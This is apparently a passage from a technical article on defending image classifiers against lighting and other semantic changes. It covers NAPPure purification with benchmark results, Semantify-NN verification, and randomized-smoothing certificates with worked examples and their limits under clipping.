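Purification cleans the image before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. DiffPure, a well-known method, adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it along with any attack noise. This suits small changes to separate pixels. A change in lighting can alter every pixel by a large amount and still leave an ordinary picture, so a denoiser is unlikely to undo it.

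Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, designed a method for changes that are more than added noise. The defender specifies the type of change, T, but does not know its parameters p. Given the altered image x′, the method looks for the original x and the parameters p that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(x+\sigma n)-x\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_1\,\phi(p) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|x'-T(x,p)\|^2$$

In the first term, D is the denoising network of a diffusion model and n is random noise of strength σ. The term is small when D can remove the noise and recover x, which it does best for images like those in its training set. The function φ in the second term penalises strong changes. The last term requires that applying the estimated change to the estimated original reproduces the image the defender received. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms.

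The search starts with x equal to the received image and the parameters p set to "no change". It then adds noise to x, runs the denoiser, and adjusts x and then p. In most of the experiments, it repeats these steps 500 times for each image before passing the result to the classifier.

A brightness factor illustrates the three terms. If a pixel has a value of 0.30, an original value of 0.60 with a factor of 0.5 explains it perfectly, and so does an original value of 0.30 with a factor of 1. The last term is therefore the same for both. The second term favors the factor of 1, and the diffusion model measures whether the whole picture looks more natural at normal brightness. If the model was trained on many dark photographs, the method may leave the picture dark.

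The tests covered blur, a square patch over part of the image, distortion and pixel noise. The table shows the percentage of 512 German traffic signs that GTSRB-CNN, a standard sign classifier, identified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial training | 61.7 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 47.9 |
| DiffPure | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 60.7 |
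| NAPPure, type of change known | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| NAPPure, one of four types | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 66.4 |

The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where ResNet50's average accuracy under the four attacks was 37.8% with NAPPure and 29.6% with DiffPure. NAPPure also lowered average accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 75.8% to 68.0%.

None of these tests changed the lighting. Nan and colleagues describe the method as a general framework that needs only a formula for the change, a penalty and a setting that means "no change". All three can be defined for lighting, for example by multiplying the image by a smooth field whose logarithm is a polynomial. Giving each pixel an independent factor would be a mistake, because the factors x′/x could then turn almost any original x into the received image x′, and the last term would rule out very little.

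Clipping also weakens the last term. If the estimated change doubles the pixel values and the received pixel is 1, every original value from 0.5 to 1 fits equally well. The diffusion model then fills in the detail on its own, with the same risk as any other repair of producing a digit that wasn't in the original.

The attacker was stronger here than in most tests of lighting defences, because Nan and colleagues generated white-box attacks separately for each defence instead of reusing images made against the undefended classifier. But useful gradients are hard to compute through hundreds of noisy steps, and poor gradients make a defence look better than it is. The patch attack was also easier to defend against than a bright spot near an edge would be, because it always covered the middle of the image, where NAPPure starts its search for a patch.

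The method is slow, and running it for more steps does not always improve accuracy. Against patches, accuracy was 72.3% after 200 steps and 74.2% after 500, but it fell to 60.7% after 1,000. The researchers suspect that the longer search fitted the parameters too closely.

### Proving that the label cannot change

All these tests can miss an attack that nobody has tried. A proof of robustness, or certificate, covers every permitted setting at once.

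Later work on lighting builds on two methods. One is Semantify-NN, which Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues introduced in 2019. It adds the lighting operation to the front of the network as extra layers, so the combined network takes a brightness shift or a contrast factor as input instead of a set of pixels. Existing verification software, which calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output over a range of inputs, can then work directly on a range of brightness or contrast values.

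The extra layers matter because they keep the pixels' shifts linked. Suppose part of the network computes the difference between two pixels with values of 0.60 and 0.50, and the shift can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. If the software treats the pixels separately, it allows 0.50 to 0.70 for the first and 0.40 to 0.60 for the second, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.30. If it accounts for both pixels receiving the same shift, the difference is always 0.10.

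TSS (2021), short for transformation-specific smoothing, classifies many randomly changed copies of the image and returns the most common label. For brightness, the defender adds a single random number b to every pixel of a copy. The guarantee follows from how often the copies get the same label, so it requires no analysis of the network's layers.

Let b follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.25, and suppose the classifier returns "stop sign" with probability p = 0.9. The other 10% of the probability belongs to shifts that give some other label. An attacker who brightens the photograph by δ moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to δ. This helps the attacker most if all the harmful shifts lie together on the bright side, beyond a threshold t that has 90% of the original curve below it:

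$$t = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.25 \times 1.28 \approx 0.32$$

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the attack, the probability of "stop sign" is therefore at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

At δ = 0.2, this is Φ(0.48), or about 0.68. It stays above one half as long as δ is less than 0.32, so no other label can have a higher probability. The same argument works for darkening, with the harmful shifts on the other side.

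In practice, the defender has to estimate p from a sample. If the classifier outputs "stop sign" for 900 of 1,000 random shifts, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 0.87, and the guaranteed shift drops to about 0.28. The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so it doesn't help if the original label was wrong.

Ordinary smoothing with separate noise for each pixel would give almost no protection here. With the same σ and p, it guarantees that the label stays the same for any change with an L2 norm below 0.32. A uniform shift of c has an L2 norm of about 388c in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, so the guarantee would only cover shifts up to 0.0008, a fifth of one level in an 8-bit file.

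### What the guarantee leaves out

The derivation assumes that shifts add up, so that brightening an image by 0.3 and then darkening it by 0.3 restores the original. Clipping pixel values at 1 breaks this assumption. If an attacker brightens a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3, it is stored as 1 instead of 1.2, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. The random copies of the attacked image are then no longer shifted versions of the original, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

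The proof still holds for shifts that clip nothing. If the values in a photograph run from 0.10 to 0.85, the attacker can darken it by up to 0.10 or brighten it by up to 0.15 without clipping. The guarantee covers only this range, not the full 0.32. If a photograph contains both pure black and pure white, any shift clips some values, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

For a single brightness shift in an 8-bit file, testing every whole-number step is often better than smoothing. There are 163 steps between −0.32 and 0.32, so this takes fewer runs than 1,000 random samples, and it includes the clipped cases. Smoothing becomes more useful for continuous changes or for several parameters at once, where the number of combinations grows quickly.

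If the attacker only darkens the image, multiplying the pixels works better than adding to them. Two brightness factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the same derivation applies to the logarithm. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guarantee covers factors down to e^−0.32, or about 0.73, which under gamma 2.2 means halving the light. Brightening by a factor can still clip pixels, but darkening cannot, so for darkening only the rounding of stored values interferes with the proof.

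Newer research extends smoothing to changes more complicated than a shift. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* cites two recent studies that certify vision systems against camera motion, and suggests combining ChromaGuard with such methods in future work. The combination is plausible because smoothing gives a large guarantee only if the classifier is usually right on the randomly changed copies, and training on similar changes should make it right more often.

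Any certificate covers only the kind of change its formula describes. A cosine-fourth vignette that lowers pixel values in the corners of a plain grey image by 36% changes each pixel by at most 0.18. That is well below 0.32, but the guarantee for uniform shifts does not cover the vignette, because the corners and the centre change by different amounts.
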